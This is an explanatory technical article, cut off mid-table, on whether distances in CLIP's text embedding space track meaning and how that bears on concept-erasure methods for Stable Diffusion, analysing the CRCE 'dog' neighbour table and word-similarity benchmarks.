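# Do distances in CLIP's text embedding space reflect meaning, and what goes wrong when concept erasure relies on them?

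## What is CLIP's text embedding space, and why does concept erasure depend on it?

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion generate a picture from a written prompt. The image generator cannot process words directly, so a separate network first converts the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In Stable Diffusion, that network is the text half of CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. A vector that represents a piece of text is called an embedding, and the space containing all such vectors is the embedding space. Researchers often treat distance in this space as a proxy for difference in meaning, so they expect "dog" to be close to "puppy" and far from "bicycle".

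Concept erasure is one of the fields that rely on this proxy. It means changing a generative model, or the vectors it receives, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a living artist's style or a real person's face. A developer could instead retrain the model on cleaned data, but that is expensive and often makes the images worse, as *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, points out. Some erasure methods use distances between CLIP vectors to decide which related concepts to erase as well and which to keep. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) reject that practice in *CRCE*, arguing that CLIP distances misrepresent how concepts relate to each other.

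### How CLIP gets its vectors

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length, so an image can be compared directly with a sentence. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained the two encoders together on images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Each training step scores every image in a batch of N image-caption pairs against every caption in the batch. Only N of the resulting N² scores belong to true pairs. The loss is low when each image scores highest with its own caption and each caption scores highest with its own image.

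Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ for the temperature, a positive number that the network learns and that controls how sharply differences in score count. The contrastive loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

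The left-hand logarithm measures how well image $i$ picks out its caption, and the right-hand one how well caption $i$ picks out its image. Take a batch of three pairs with these invented scores:

| | "a dog" | "a cat" | "a bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| photo of a cat | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| photo of a bicycle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With $\tau = 0.05$, the scores for the dog photo become 6, 5 and 2. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the correct caption a probability of 0.72. The penalty is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33, and it is the same for the cat photo. The bicycle photo's correct caption has a probability of 0.96, so its penalty is only 0.04. The average penalty is 0.23, and because this table is symmetric, the caption-to-image direction has the same average.

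The dog and cat photos account for about 95% of that loss, so the next update will mostly push the dog photo away from the cat caption and the cat photo away from the dog caption. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions. But every product in the formula pairs an image with a text, never one text with another. The distance between "dog" and "cat" as texts is therefore a by-product of matching each text to its images, and the loss doesn't directly require that distance to reflect meaning.

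### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

The product $u_i \cdot v_j$ in the loss is a cosine similarity. For any two vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some papers on erasure report Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, and treat it as a separate piece of evidence. For vectors of length 1 it is not separate. Expanding the square gives

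$$\|a-b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,a\cdot b=2\,(1-\cos(a,b))$$

so the distance is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos(a,b))}$. It falls whenever the cosine rises, and the two measures always rank neighbours in the same order. The figures that Xue and colleagues print for "dog" and "cat" fit this exactly, since a cosine of 0.9122 converts to a distance of 0.4190. An objection to cosine similarity as a guide to meaning is thus also an objection to Euclidean distance, and agreement between the two adds no support to either.

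### The pooled embedding and the conditioning sequence

CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for every token (a word or a fragment of one). To score a caption against an image, CLIP takes the last-layer vector at the end-of-text marker, normalises it, and multiplies it by a projection matrix that maps it into the space it shares with images. The result is the pooled embedding, the single vector that we have so far called "the vector of a text". "CLIP similarity" usually means similarity measured with this embedding.

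Stable Diffusion receives something else. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step with a network called a U-Net, and the prompt steers each step through a mechanism called cross-attention. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design on which Stable Diffusion rests. The text encoder passes on a list of M vectors, one per token, and this list is the conditioning sequence. Calling it $C$, and the current state of the image $z$, each cross-attention layer computes

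$$Q=W_Q z,\quad K=W_K C,\quad V=W_V C,\qquad \text{output}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each location in the image produces a query ($Q$) and compares it with a key ($K$) for every token. The comparison yields weights, and the location then takes in a weighted average of the tokens' values ($V$). The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the only route by which text enters the picture, which explains why so many erasure methods edit precisely those two.

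Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not use the pooled text embedding. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) compares the Stable Diffusion versions and lists the pooled text embedding as "N/A" for versions 1.4 to 2.1.

Distances between pooled embeddings should bear some relation to what the U-Net receives, because the same transformer produces both, but the relation may not be close. The contrastive loss uses only the last-layer vector at the closing marker, while the U-Net also receives the vectors at the other positions. The pooled embedding also passes through a projection matrix that Stable Diffusion skips, and Stable Diffusion applies its own projections in every cross-attention layer. A projection can change which vectors are nearest to each other. For example, take $p=(1,1)$, $q=(1,-1)$ and $r=(0.2,1)$. The cosine of $p$ with $r$ is 0.83 and with $q$ it is 0, so $r$ is nearer to $p$.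 If the second coordinate shrinks to a tenth, as it easily could under a projection matrix, the cosine with $r$ becomes 0.93 and the cosine with $q$ becomes 0.98, so $q$ is nearer. The identity relating cosine to Euclidean distance also no longer holds, because nothing rescales the vectors in the sequence to length 1.

Computing a single similarity score for two expressions also requires a single vector for each. A conditioning sequence has many vectors, so one has to choose which positions to compare or how to average them. Distances between pooled embeddings are best treated as indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion's behaviour.

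### What an erasure method tries to do

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, state the goal of erasure as two conditions. For every prompt that asks for the target concept, the probability of an unwanted image must stay below a small tolerance. For every prompt on a list of things to preserve, the edited model's distribution of images must stay close to the original model's.

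Under-erasure means that a model can still generate the target concept or a coreferential concept. Xue and colleagues use "coreferential" for synonyms and any other expression that leads to the same concept, such as "the first mouse character by Walt Disney" for Mickey Mouse. Their lists of coreferential concepts also include kinds of the target, such as "guard dog" for "dog". Over-erasure is damage to retained concepts, which are related to the target but distinct from it, as "cat" is to "dog".

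An erasure method can easily avoid leaving coreferential concepts intact by damaging concepts it should retain, or the reverse. Xue and colleagues erased everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods and had a vision-language model check whether each image showed the concept in the prompt. Before any edit, it recognised the target in 83.33% of cases, held-out coreferential concepts in 91.60% and held-out retained concepts in 80.63%. After an edit with ESD-x, which fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, the figures were 3.33%, 39.92% and 69.89%. After Receler, which adds small trained modules and hardens them against adversarial prompts, they were 2.40%, 7.09% and 8.71%. The two methods look about equally good on the target alone, even though ESD-x left two-fifths of the coreferential images recognisable and Receler made nearly all the images of retained concepts unrecognisable.

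The two conditions are hard to optimise directly, so methods train towards a substitute. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe a principle that much earlier work shares: map the target concept to an anchor, a concept or an empty prompt whose behaviour will replace it. Their formula protects one neutral concept. Extended to a list of retained concepts, it reads

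$$\min_{\theta'}\;\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_{\text{target}})-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_{\text{anchor}})\|^2+\lambda\sum_{r}\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_r)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ is the noise that the original model predicts when it receives prompt $c$, $\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)$ is the edited model's prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how much preservation counts. The left-hand term makes the edited model respond to the target as the original responds to the anchor. The sum holds everything on the retained list in place. (Bui and colleagues' own name for the anchor is "target concept", an easy way to misread their paper.)

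In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), an early example of the approach, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues replaced Grumpy Cat, a particular cat famous from internet pictures, with "cat". They trained the model so that the prompt "a cute little Grumpy Cat" produced what "a cute little cat" had produced.

Not every method fits the formula. *M-ErasureBench* divides the field into anchor-based and anchor-free methods. ESD, on which Xue and colleagues build their own method, names no replacement concept. It compares the original model's noise prediction with the prompt and without it, and trains the edited model towards

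$$\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)]$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\eta$ is a strength setting. That is a push away from the concept, with no retained list and so no need to measure any distance.

In other methods the geometry matters mechanically, whether or not anyone measures it. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips training and solves for new key and value matrices in one calculation. For a single target vector $c$ and preserved vectors $p$, it minimises $\|Wc-W_0c^*\|^2+\sum_p\|Wp-W_0p\|^2$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $c^*$ the anchor's vector. The solution changes the matrix by

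$$\Delta W=W_0(c^*-c)\,c^{\top}N^{-1},\qquad N=cc^{\top}+\sum_p pp^{\top}$$

This change also moves the output for any other concept vector $q$, by $|c^{\top}N^{-1}q|\,/\,c^{\top}N^{-1}c$ times as much as it moves the target's. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for preserved concepts and observe damage to those concepts in practice, even though the objective contains a term for preserving them.

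So erasing a target also affects vectors that overlap with the target's. The overlap that matters is weighted by $N^{-1}$, which depends on everything on the preserved list, and it is between vectors inside the conditioning sequence. A plain cosine between pooled embeddings leaves out $N^{-1}$ and compares different vectors, so it reflects this overlap only indirectly.

### Where distance enters

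The general objective leaves three choices open, and CLIP distance can settle each of them.

Erasing a concept involves choosing which related concepts to erase with it. If the target list contains only "dog", "puppy" may remain. The RealEra method tries to prevent this by sampling random points within a sphere around the target's embedding and erasing those too.

Concept erasure also requires choosing which concepts to protect. Nobody can list every concept that should survive, so a sensible list focuses on those most at risk, and closeness to the target is an obvious way to guess which those are. Xue and colleagues use this guess too. A large language model draws up their list of retained concepts, but they want concepts close enough to the target in the embedding space that an imprecise erasure would damage them. They say "airplane" would be too easy a test when the target is "dog".

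Erasure methods also need an anchor, the concept that replaces the target. Kumari and colleagues want one that is similar to the target or a broader category containing it. To remove an artist's style, they used generic painting as the anchor and collected prompts for it by searching for text similar to the word "painting" in CLIP's feature space. Zhang and colleagues compute an anchor by projecting the target's vector onto the space spanned by a set of safe concepts, which gives the point in that space at the smallest Euclidean distance from the target. Bui and colleagues' intuition for keeping the anchor close is that turning "English Springer" into "dog" should disturb the model's weights less than turning it into "a photo".

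These uses rely on distance in different ways. Erasing every neighbour works only if neighbours mean the same as the target. A protection list built from neighbours works if closeness to the target predicts damage from erasure, and it requires that some neighbours differ from the target in meaning. A nearby anchor is useful if it keeps the edit small. CLIP distance could therefore be a poor guide to meaning and still be useful for choosing protection lists and anchors.

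The objection from Xue and colleagues is broader than this. In Appendix A.2, just after describing RealEra, they write that relying on geometric assumptions about CLIP's embedding space "fundamentally misrepresents the true semantic relationships between concepts". In the main text they argue only that the geometry is not the right way to fully determine what a model should erase. To support the appendix claim, they refer to a short earlier passage in which they cite previous studies of human perception and examine one target word, "dog". They find that "cat" lies closer to it than "service dog" does. This is little evidence for a word as strong as "fundamentally", though the claim may still be true. They are also making two separate claims, that CLIP distances fail to track meaning and that this failure is what makes erasure go wrong.

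### Which generators still use CLIP

The dispute matters less if image generators have stopped using CLIP, and some have partly moved away from it. Podell and colleagues list the text encoders for the Stable Diffusion versions up to SDXL, and *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists them for two later models. In the table, OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and T5-XXL is a large text encoder from Google trained only on text.

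| Generator | Text encoders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Podell and colleagues |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | CLIP L/14, CLIP G/14 and T5-XXL | Kang and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL | Kang and colleagues |

SDXL joins the token vectors of its two encoders end to end, so each token has 2,048 numbers instead of 768. It also takes in a pooled embedding from the larger encoder, so pooled distances describe part of its actual input. The FLUX.1 entry is based on Kang and colleagues' description of the text tokens that the model processes jointly with the image. It doesn't rule out a pooled CLIP vector, which can reach a generator by a separate route, as it does in SDXL. In both Stable Diffusion 3.0 and FLUX.1, the text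 vectors also change from block to block as the network processes them alongside the image, so distances at the encoder's output describe only their initial values.

Erasure research has been slow to move to newer models. In 2025 Xue and colleagues still chose Stable Diffusion 1.4 for its popularity and its "quasi benchmark status". Zhang and colleagues test their method on several versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX. *GrOCE* (2025) covers Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, but its comparison across the three uses 80 prompts about four cartoon characters. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares its method with 15 others on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 11 on Stable Diffusion 3, and its researchers had to adapt four of those 11 to the newer model themselves.

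Xue and colleagues ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has one CLIP encoder, ViT-L. Their sentence is about "the CLIP embedding space" in general, but their erasure results concern only that generator. Distances measured in ViT-L give no information about the token vectors that T5-XXL supplies to FLUX.1.

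## Are the nearest neighbours of "dog" other words for dogs?

Most of them are, at least among the thirty expressions that Xue and colleagues compared with "dog". Eight of the ten closest are coreferential concepts, such as "family dog" and "pooch". The other two, "cat" and "pig", are retained concepts.

These measurements, from an appendix to *CRCE*, are the only CLIP distances Xue and colleagues publish to support their claim. The table gives all of them, with each list sorted from nearest to farthest.

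| Coreferential | Cosine | Distance | Retained | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| family dog | 0.9213 | 0.3967 | cat | 0.9122 | 0.4190 |
| pet dog | 0.9199 | 0.4002 | pig | 0.8913 | 0.4662 |
| pooch | 0.9166 | 0.4083 | wolf | 0.8734 | 0.5031 |
| puppy | 0.9122 | 0.4190 | fox | 0.8724 | 0.5051 |
| house dog | 0.9112 | 0.4213 | dingo | 0.8564 | 0.5359 |
| domestic dog | 0.8927 | 0.4633 | goat | 0.8431 | 0.5602 |
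| working dog | 0.8853 | 0.4790 | monkey | 0.8288 | 0.5851 |
| dog breed | 0.8853 | 0.4791 | sheep | 0.8247 | 0.5921 |
| canine companion | 0.8843 | 0.4810 | domestic cat | 0.8212 | 0.5980 |
| show dog | 0.8827 | 0.4845 | coyote | 0.8105 | 0.6156 |
| guard dog | 0.8695 | 0.5109 | jackal | 0.7756 | 0.6699 |
| service dog | 0.8580 | 0.5328 | ferret | 0.7746 | 0.6715 |
| mongrel | 0.8559 | 0.5369 | hyena | 0.7200 | 0.7484 |
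| guide dog | 0.8549 | 0.5388 | raccoon dog | 0.7182 | 0.7508 |
| hound | 0.8377 | 0.5697 | dhole | 0.7176 | 0.7515 |

Xue and colleagues point out the rows that look wrong. "Cat" (0.912) and "pig" (0.891) are both closer to "dog" than "service dog" (0.858) is, and "hound" (0.838) is further away than even "goat". They acknowledge that coreferential concepts generally score high, but they don't count how often the order is wrong. The counts, averages and radii below are new calculations from their figures.

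### Ranking the two lists

Pairing every coreferential concept with every retained one gives 15 × 15 = 225 pairs. The coreferential concept is closer to "dog" in 190 of them, or about 84%. The retained concept is closer in 34, and in the remaining pair "puppy" ties with "cat". If distance carried no information about which list a word belongs to, we would expect the coreferential concept to be closer about half the time. The average cosine similarity to "dog" is 0.886 for the coreferential list and 0.816 for the retained one.

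"Cat" and "pig" account for 20 of the 34 reversals. "Cat" is closer to "dog" than 11 coreferential concepts are, and "pig" is closer than nine. Without those two words the success rate would be 93%, but that is no reason to drop them, since an erasure of "dog" should spare concepts like "cat".

The order within the coreferential list also makes some sense. The four expressions for a dog that lives with people ("family", "pet", "house" and "domestic dog") average 0.911, while the five that describe a job or role ("working", "show", "guard", "service" and "guide dog") average 0.870. Someone who writes just "dog" probably means a pet more often than a guide dog.

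### Drawing a boundary

An erasure method has to decide whether to erase each concept, so a good ranking is not enough. RealEra uses a sphere around the target to decide, so it matters whether any sphere around "dog" contains the right words.

No sphere centred on "dog" contains all 15 coreferential concepts without also containing retained ones. Including all 15 requires a radius of about 0.570, which also takes in six retained concepts: "cat", "pig", "wolf", "fox", "dingo" and "goat". Excluding every retained concept requires a radius below 0.419, which leaves only "family dog", "pet dog" and "pooch" inside. No radius sorts more than 24 of the 30 concepts correctly. A radius of 0.54 reaches that number, with 14 coreferential concepts and five retained ones inside the sphere.

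This is a problem for any method that uses a sphere around a word to find its synonyms, but it is weaker evidence that the space itself misrepresents meaning. A sphere uses one number per word, its distance from "dog", whereas the pooled embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4's version of CLIP has 768 numbers. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can split thirty points into any two groups, barring unusual coincidences in their positions. Some flat boundary therefore almost certainly separates these two lists, but that is little evidence that the space reflects meaning, because a boundary could separate two random lists just as well. Testing whether a boundary drawn with some of the words also sorts the others would be more informative, but Xue and colleagues did not do this.

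"Closer in meaning" could also refer to either inclusion or similarity. A service dog is a kind of dog and a cat isn't, but it isn't obviously wrong to call a cat, a common four-legged pet, more similar to the typical dog than a dog with a harness and a job. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't record that one concept includes another. Erasure depends on inclusion, and similarity is at best a rough substitute for it. Xue and colleagues would need human ratings of these pairs to show that CLIP gets similarity itself wrong, and they collected none.

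### Patterns besides meaning

Some of the distances are hard to explain by either inclusion or similarity, most clearly that of "domestic cat". Nearly everyone who says "cat" means a domestic cat, yet adding "domestic" moves the expression from joint fourth to 24th among the thirty. The cosine falls from 0.912 to 0.821, a larger difference than the 0.070 between the averages of the two lists.

A two-word expression may lie further from "dog" simply because it has an extra word, which would make it partly unfair to compare "cat" with "service dog". Among the two-word expressions, all 11 coreferential concepts are closer to "dog" than either "domestic cat" or "raccoon dog", so all 22 pairs are in the right order. However, this comparison includes only two retained concepts. Among the single words, the coreferential concept is closer in 40 of 52 pairs (77%), so differences in length cannot account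 for all the errors.

Longer expressions don't always score lower, either. The 11 two-word coreferential concepts average 0.888, and the four single words average 0.881. Ten of those 11 contain the word "dog", which may make up for the extra word. But sharing the word isn't enough for a high score, since "raccoon dog", a wild animal related to foxes, comes second to last.

A word's rarity may also affect its score. The dhole, a wild dog from Asia, looks far more like a dog than a pig does, yet "dhole" has the lowest score in the table. "Coyote" and "jackal", also members of the dog family, score below "goat", "monkey" and "sheep". The four retained concepts with the highest scores are all short, common words. CLIP's training data may have included too few captions about dholes for it to learn where the word belongs, and Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, connect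 a concept's frequency in the training data with how CLIP embeds it. But there are exceptions in the table. "Pooch" comes third although it is hardly an everyday word, and the common word "sheep" comes below "dingo". These thirty words weren't chosen to test the effect of rarity, so we can't use them to separate the effects of frequency, wording and meaning.

### What one table can support

"Dog" is one of 50 targets in *CorefConcept*, a dataset by Xue and colleagues that covers 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. Each target has 15 coreferential and 15 retained concepts, and they published 30 of the 1,500 possible comparisons. The result for "dog" may not carry over to people, whose coreferential concepts are often descriptions. The list for Tom Cruise includes "Ethan Hunt" and "box-office megastar", which refer to him in a very different way from how "pooch" refers to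 a dog.

A language model, ChatGPT-o1, also wrote the lists. It was instructed to list coreferential concepts that are visually related to the target, ordered from a synonym down to the loosest association. The results are uneven. For "bat (animal)", the coreferential list includes "bat-like mammal", and the retained list includes "angel". In the "dog" lists, "dog breed" names a classification rather than an animal, and some zoologists count the dingo as a domestic dog, though the success rate stays at about 84% when "dingo" is moved to the other list.

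The choice of retained concepts matters more. Xue and colleagues deliberately chose only concepts close to "dog", and all 15 are mammals, which makes the table a hard test of CLIP. Distance would very probably separate the lists better if the retained list included "airplane" and "teapot". Without any such words, the raw scores also have no baseline. We can't judge whether a cosine of 0.72 for "dhole" is high without knowing the score for "teapot".

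These thirty expressions may not include the nearest neighbours of "dog" in CLIP's whole vocabulary. A wider search might find many words for dogs, or for other things, that are closer to "dog" than "cat" is.

Xue and colleagues do not state which of CLIP's outputs they compared. All thirty distances match those calculated from cosine similarity, to within rounding, so the vectors had length 1. They could be normalised pooled embeddings, but they could also be averages of the token vectors rescaled to length 1. If Xue and colleagues used the pooled embedding, the table compares vectors that Stable Diffusion 1.4 never receives.

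The reporting also contains small errors. The appendix text lists the similarity of "cat" as 0.9128 in one place and 0.9126 in another, but the table lists 0.9122. The text also gives "puppy" the value that the table gives "pooch". The exact tie between "puppy" and "cat" may be a copying error too. These discrepancies don't change the overall result, because they affect only which of those two words ranks higher, which is one pair in 225.

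### The two studies cited for the general claim

Besides the "dog" example, Xue and colleagues cite two recent papers, both about images, to support their claim that human perception of semantic similarity "does not always correspond" with cosine distances in CLIP's space.

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, showed people a reference image and two variations, and asked which variation was more similar to the reference. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate all three images from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name, so the images shared a category but differed in things like pose, colour and layout. They started with 100,000 sets of three and kept about 20,000 that had at least six votes, all in agreement.

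On the test portion of these sets, the cosine between CLIP's image embeddings matched people's choice of variation in 81.8% to 83.1% of cases, depending on the version of CLIP. Guessing would give 50%. DINO, a vision model trained without captions, reached 90.1%, and DreamSim, a combination of models that Fu and colleagues tuned on human choices, reached 96.2%. CLIP misses some similarities that are obvious to people, but comparing one dog picture with another can't show whether "cat" is too close to "dog".

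Fu and colleagues also tested the models on THINGS, a dataset of human judgements about images from different categories, which is closer to the question here. CLIP and its open reimplementation agreed with people more than the other models did, and tuning on the new data reduced agreement. Fu and colleagues took this as a sign that CLIP is better suited to high-level similarity than to appearance. The paper that Xue and colleagues cite against CLIP therefore counts somewhat in CLIP's favour on categories, although it tests the image encoder, not the text encoder.

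The other citation is to the preprint *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, which Li, Koh and Du (2025) published in revised form as *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP with the Same Vision Encoder*. It is about why CLIP fails at visual reasoning, such as telling whether one object is to the left or right of another. In one such test, CLIP chose the correct caption for 49.0% of images, about as often as guessing would. It was correct on both images in only 1.9% of matched pairs.

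Li and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives images through CLIP's own image encoder, to produce a single vector for an image together with a question about it. They left the image encoder unchanged and again compared vectors by cosine. The model now chose correctly for 97.1% of the images. When they left the question out, accuracy fell back to 49.5%.

So the image encoder had picked up the objects' positions, but CLIP's single vector for the image did not make them usable. This finding concerns how much information one vector retains, and it involves no human ratings of similarity and no distances between texts. Li and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that CLIP's text encoder drops relevant details, which would have supported the claim in *CRCE* more directly.

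Their result also suggests some caution about assuming that a model will confuse two concepts because their embeddings are close. A network that receives more than the single pooled vector, such as Stable Diffusion's U-Net, which reads the whole conditioning sequence, may be able to tell apart concepts whose pooled vectors are very similar. "Cat" and "dog" may have a cosine similarity of 0.91, but in Xue and colleagues' tests the unedited model still drew most retained concepts recognisably.

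## How well does CLIP text similarity match human judgements of meaning on larger tests?

CLIP text similarity matches human judgements fairly well on a small set of noun pairs and on whole sentences, and badly on verbs. The thirty cosines for "dog" came without human ratings, but linguists and psychologists have collected thousands of such ratings for other purposes, and researchers have compared CLIP's text vectors with them. The results depend a good deal on which relation between words the raters had in mind.

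### Four ways in which two words can be close

"Cup" and "mug" are similar because they name nearly the same thing. "Cup" and "coffee" name different things, but they are related because they occur together. A dog is a kind of animal, and linguists call this relation hypernymy, with "animal" as the hypernym and "dog" as the hyponym. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they have a lot in common because both describe temperature.

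A cosine is a single number that is the same in both directions, so it can measure similarity or relatedness but not fully both. A measure of similarity should put "mug" much closer to "cup" than "coffee" is, while a measure of relatedness might put "coffee" as close to "cup" as "mug" is, or closer. This matters for erasure because someone who wants to remove coffee from a model's pictures usually wants to keep the cups.

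Because cosine similarity is symmetric, it can't show that "animal" is the category and "dog" the member. Chen (2025), in *Robin, a Type of Cat*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, adds that two members of the same category, such as "robin" and "dove", also tend to be similar, so a high score doesn't distinguish them from a category and its member. The high score for "cat" in the "dog" table is another example.

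Opposition is also hard to represent with cosines, even though they can be negative. If "hot" and "cold" pointed in exactly opposite directions, any third word's cosine with "hot" would be minus its cosine with "cold", so "temperature" could not be close to both. If "hot" and "cold" had a cosine of about 0, it would not distinguish them from unrelated words.

### Word and sentence ratings

The most favourable evidence comes from Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, which compared CLIP's text encoder with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. CLIP's text encoder uses the GPT-2 architecture, so the two differ mainly in their training. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word of a text, and CLIP was trained to match captions to images. The GPT-2 model they tested had 124 million parameters.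 The CLIP text encoder had 63 million, fewer than the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

For the word tests, Wolfe and Caliskan entered each word on its own and took the cosine between the vectors of the two words in each pair. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the cosines and the human ratings, which is 1 if the two rank all the pairs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Every comparison is between two texts, so the results bear directly on text neighbourhoods.

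In the table, "word" means the vector at the word's last token and "marker" means the vector at the end-of-text marker.

| Test | What people rated | CLIP word, best layer | CLIP word, last layer | CLIP marker, last layer | GPT-2 marker, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | similarity of 65 noun pairs | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| WordSim-353 | relatedness of 353 word pairs | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
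| SimLex-999 | similarity of 999 word pairs | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| SimVerb-3500 | similarity of 3,500 verb pairs | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The 0.88 correlation with RG-65 was a record for a method that learns only from collected text and images, but it comes from the eighth of the encoder's twelve layers, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the last. In the last layer, the correlation is 0.70 for the word vectors, which are the nearest equivalent to what the U-Net receives, and 0.73 for the marker's vector, which CLIP projects to make the pooled embedding.

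As a rough guide, if both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that CLIP and the human raters put two randomly chosen word pairs in the same order about 77% of the time. The same conversion gives 65% for WordSim-353, 62% for SimLex-999 and 54% for SimVerb-3500, compared with 50% for guessing.

RG-65 is also the least demanding of the four tests. Its pairs range from near-synonyms, such as "gem" and "jewel", to unrelated words, such as "rooster" and "voyage", so an encoder can get most of the order right by telling those extremes apart. Erasure requires finer distinctions among words that are all fairly close to the target, and an encoder can score well on RG-65 while getting many of those distinctions wrong. The score of 0.73 is also imprecise because the test has only 65 pairs, which gives a usual 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.83.

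The other tests, on which CLIP scored low, include many words unlike most erasure targets, which are objects, people and styles. SimVerb-3500 contains only verbs, and a third of SimLex-999 consists of verbs and adjectives. Wolfe and Caliskan do not report the SimLex nouns separately, so CLIP may do better on the words that matter for erasure than 0.34 suggests. The gap between WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 does not establish that CLIP captures relatedness better than similarity, because the two tests use different words and GPT-2 shows a gap in the same direction.

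CLIP does better on sentences. The Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark contains pairs of sentences from news, forums and image captions, which people rated for how close they are in meaning. On the 1,379 test pairs, the marker in CLIP's last layer reached a correlation of 0.73 with those ratings, while GPT-2 did not exceed 0.45 at any layer. The captions may have helped CLIP, since it trained on that kind of text.

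GPT-2 is a weak baseline on this test. Its vectors are severely anisotropic, meaning that they crowd into a few directions, so nearly all cosines are close to 1. Wolfe and Caliskan found an average cosine of at least 0.97 between GPT-2's marker vectors for different test sentences, against 0.25 in CLIP's last layer. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) reports that correcting for this crowding raised GPT-2's score on the same benchmark from 24.8 to 62.3 out of 100, and that BERT, another text-only model of the period, reached 66.0. CLIP without any correction still beats the corrected GPT-2, but its lead is 11 points instead of the 28 it has over the uncorrected one.

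Later comparisons have been less favourable to CLIP. Chen reviews several, including one from 2023 in which Chen, Chen, Diao, Wan and Wang compared CLIP with BERT. CLIP did poorly on general sentence similarity but beat BERT on another text-only task, deciding whether two captions described the same image. This suggests that closeness in CLIP's text space partly depends on whether two texts could go with the same picture. For erasing things from pictures, that may even be more useful than closeness in dictionary meaning. It may also explain why CLIP does so badly on verbs, since many verbs with different meanings go with similar photographs.

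### Is a dog an animal?

HyperLex is a set of word pairs that people rated for how much one word is a type of the other. The ratings are graded because people consider some members of a category more typical than others. Chen gives the example of a robin, which is a more typical bird than a penguin.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, tested CLIP on HyperLex. They did not use cosine similarity between the two words. Instead they put each word into the phrase "a picture of a ...", and brought in a third vector $r$, the embedding of an empty text. An empty caption could accompany almost any image, so they treat it as the most general text there is. For a general word with vector $e$ and a specific word with vector $e'$, their score is the exterior angle

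$$\Xi_r(e,e')=\arccos\left(\frac{(e-r)\cdot(e'-e)}{\|e-r\|\,\|e'-e\|}\right)$$

The exterior angle is the change in direction at "animal" on a path from the empty text to "animal" and then to "cat". If "cat" lies beyond "animal" in roughly the same direction, the angle is small, which counts as evidence that a cat is a type of animal.

The order of the words now matters. For example, three invented vectors of length 1 in a plane could represent the empty text at 0°, "animal" at 40° and "cat" at 70°. The path from the empty text to "animal" and then to "cat" turns by 35°, while the path to "cat" and then to "animal" turns by 160°. The cosine between the two words is 0.87 in either order.

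The table gives the correlations between this score and the human ratings, and those for two methods that do not use CLIP. The last two columns show the results after Alper and Averbuch-Elor trained the text encoders further on captions arranged from general to specific.

| Method | All words | Nouns | All words, after training | Nouns, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
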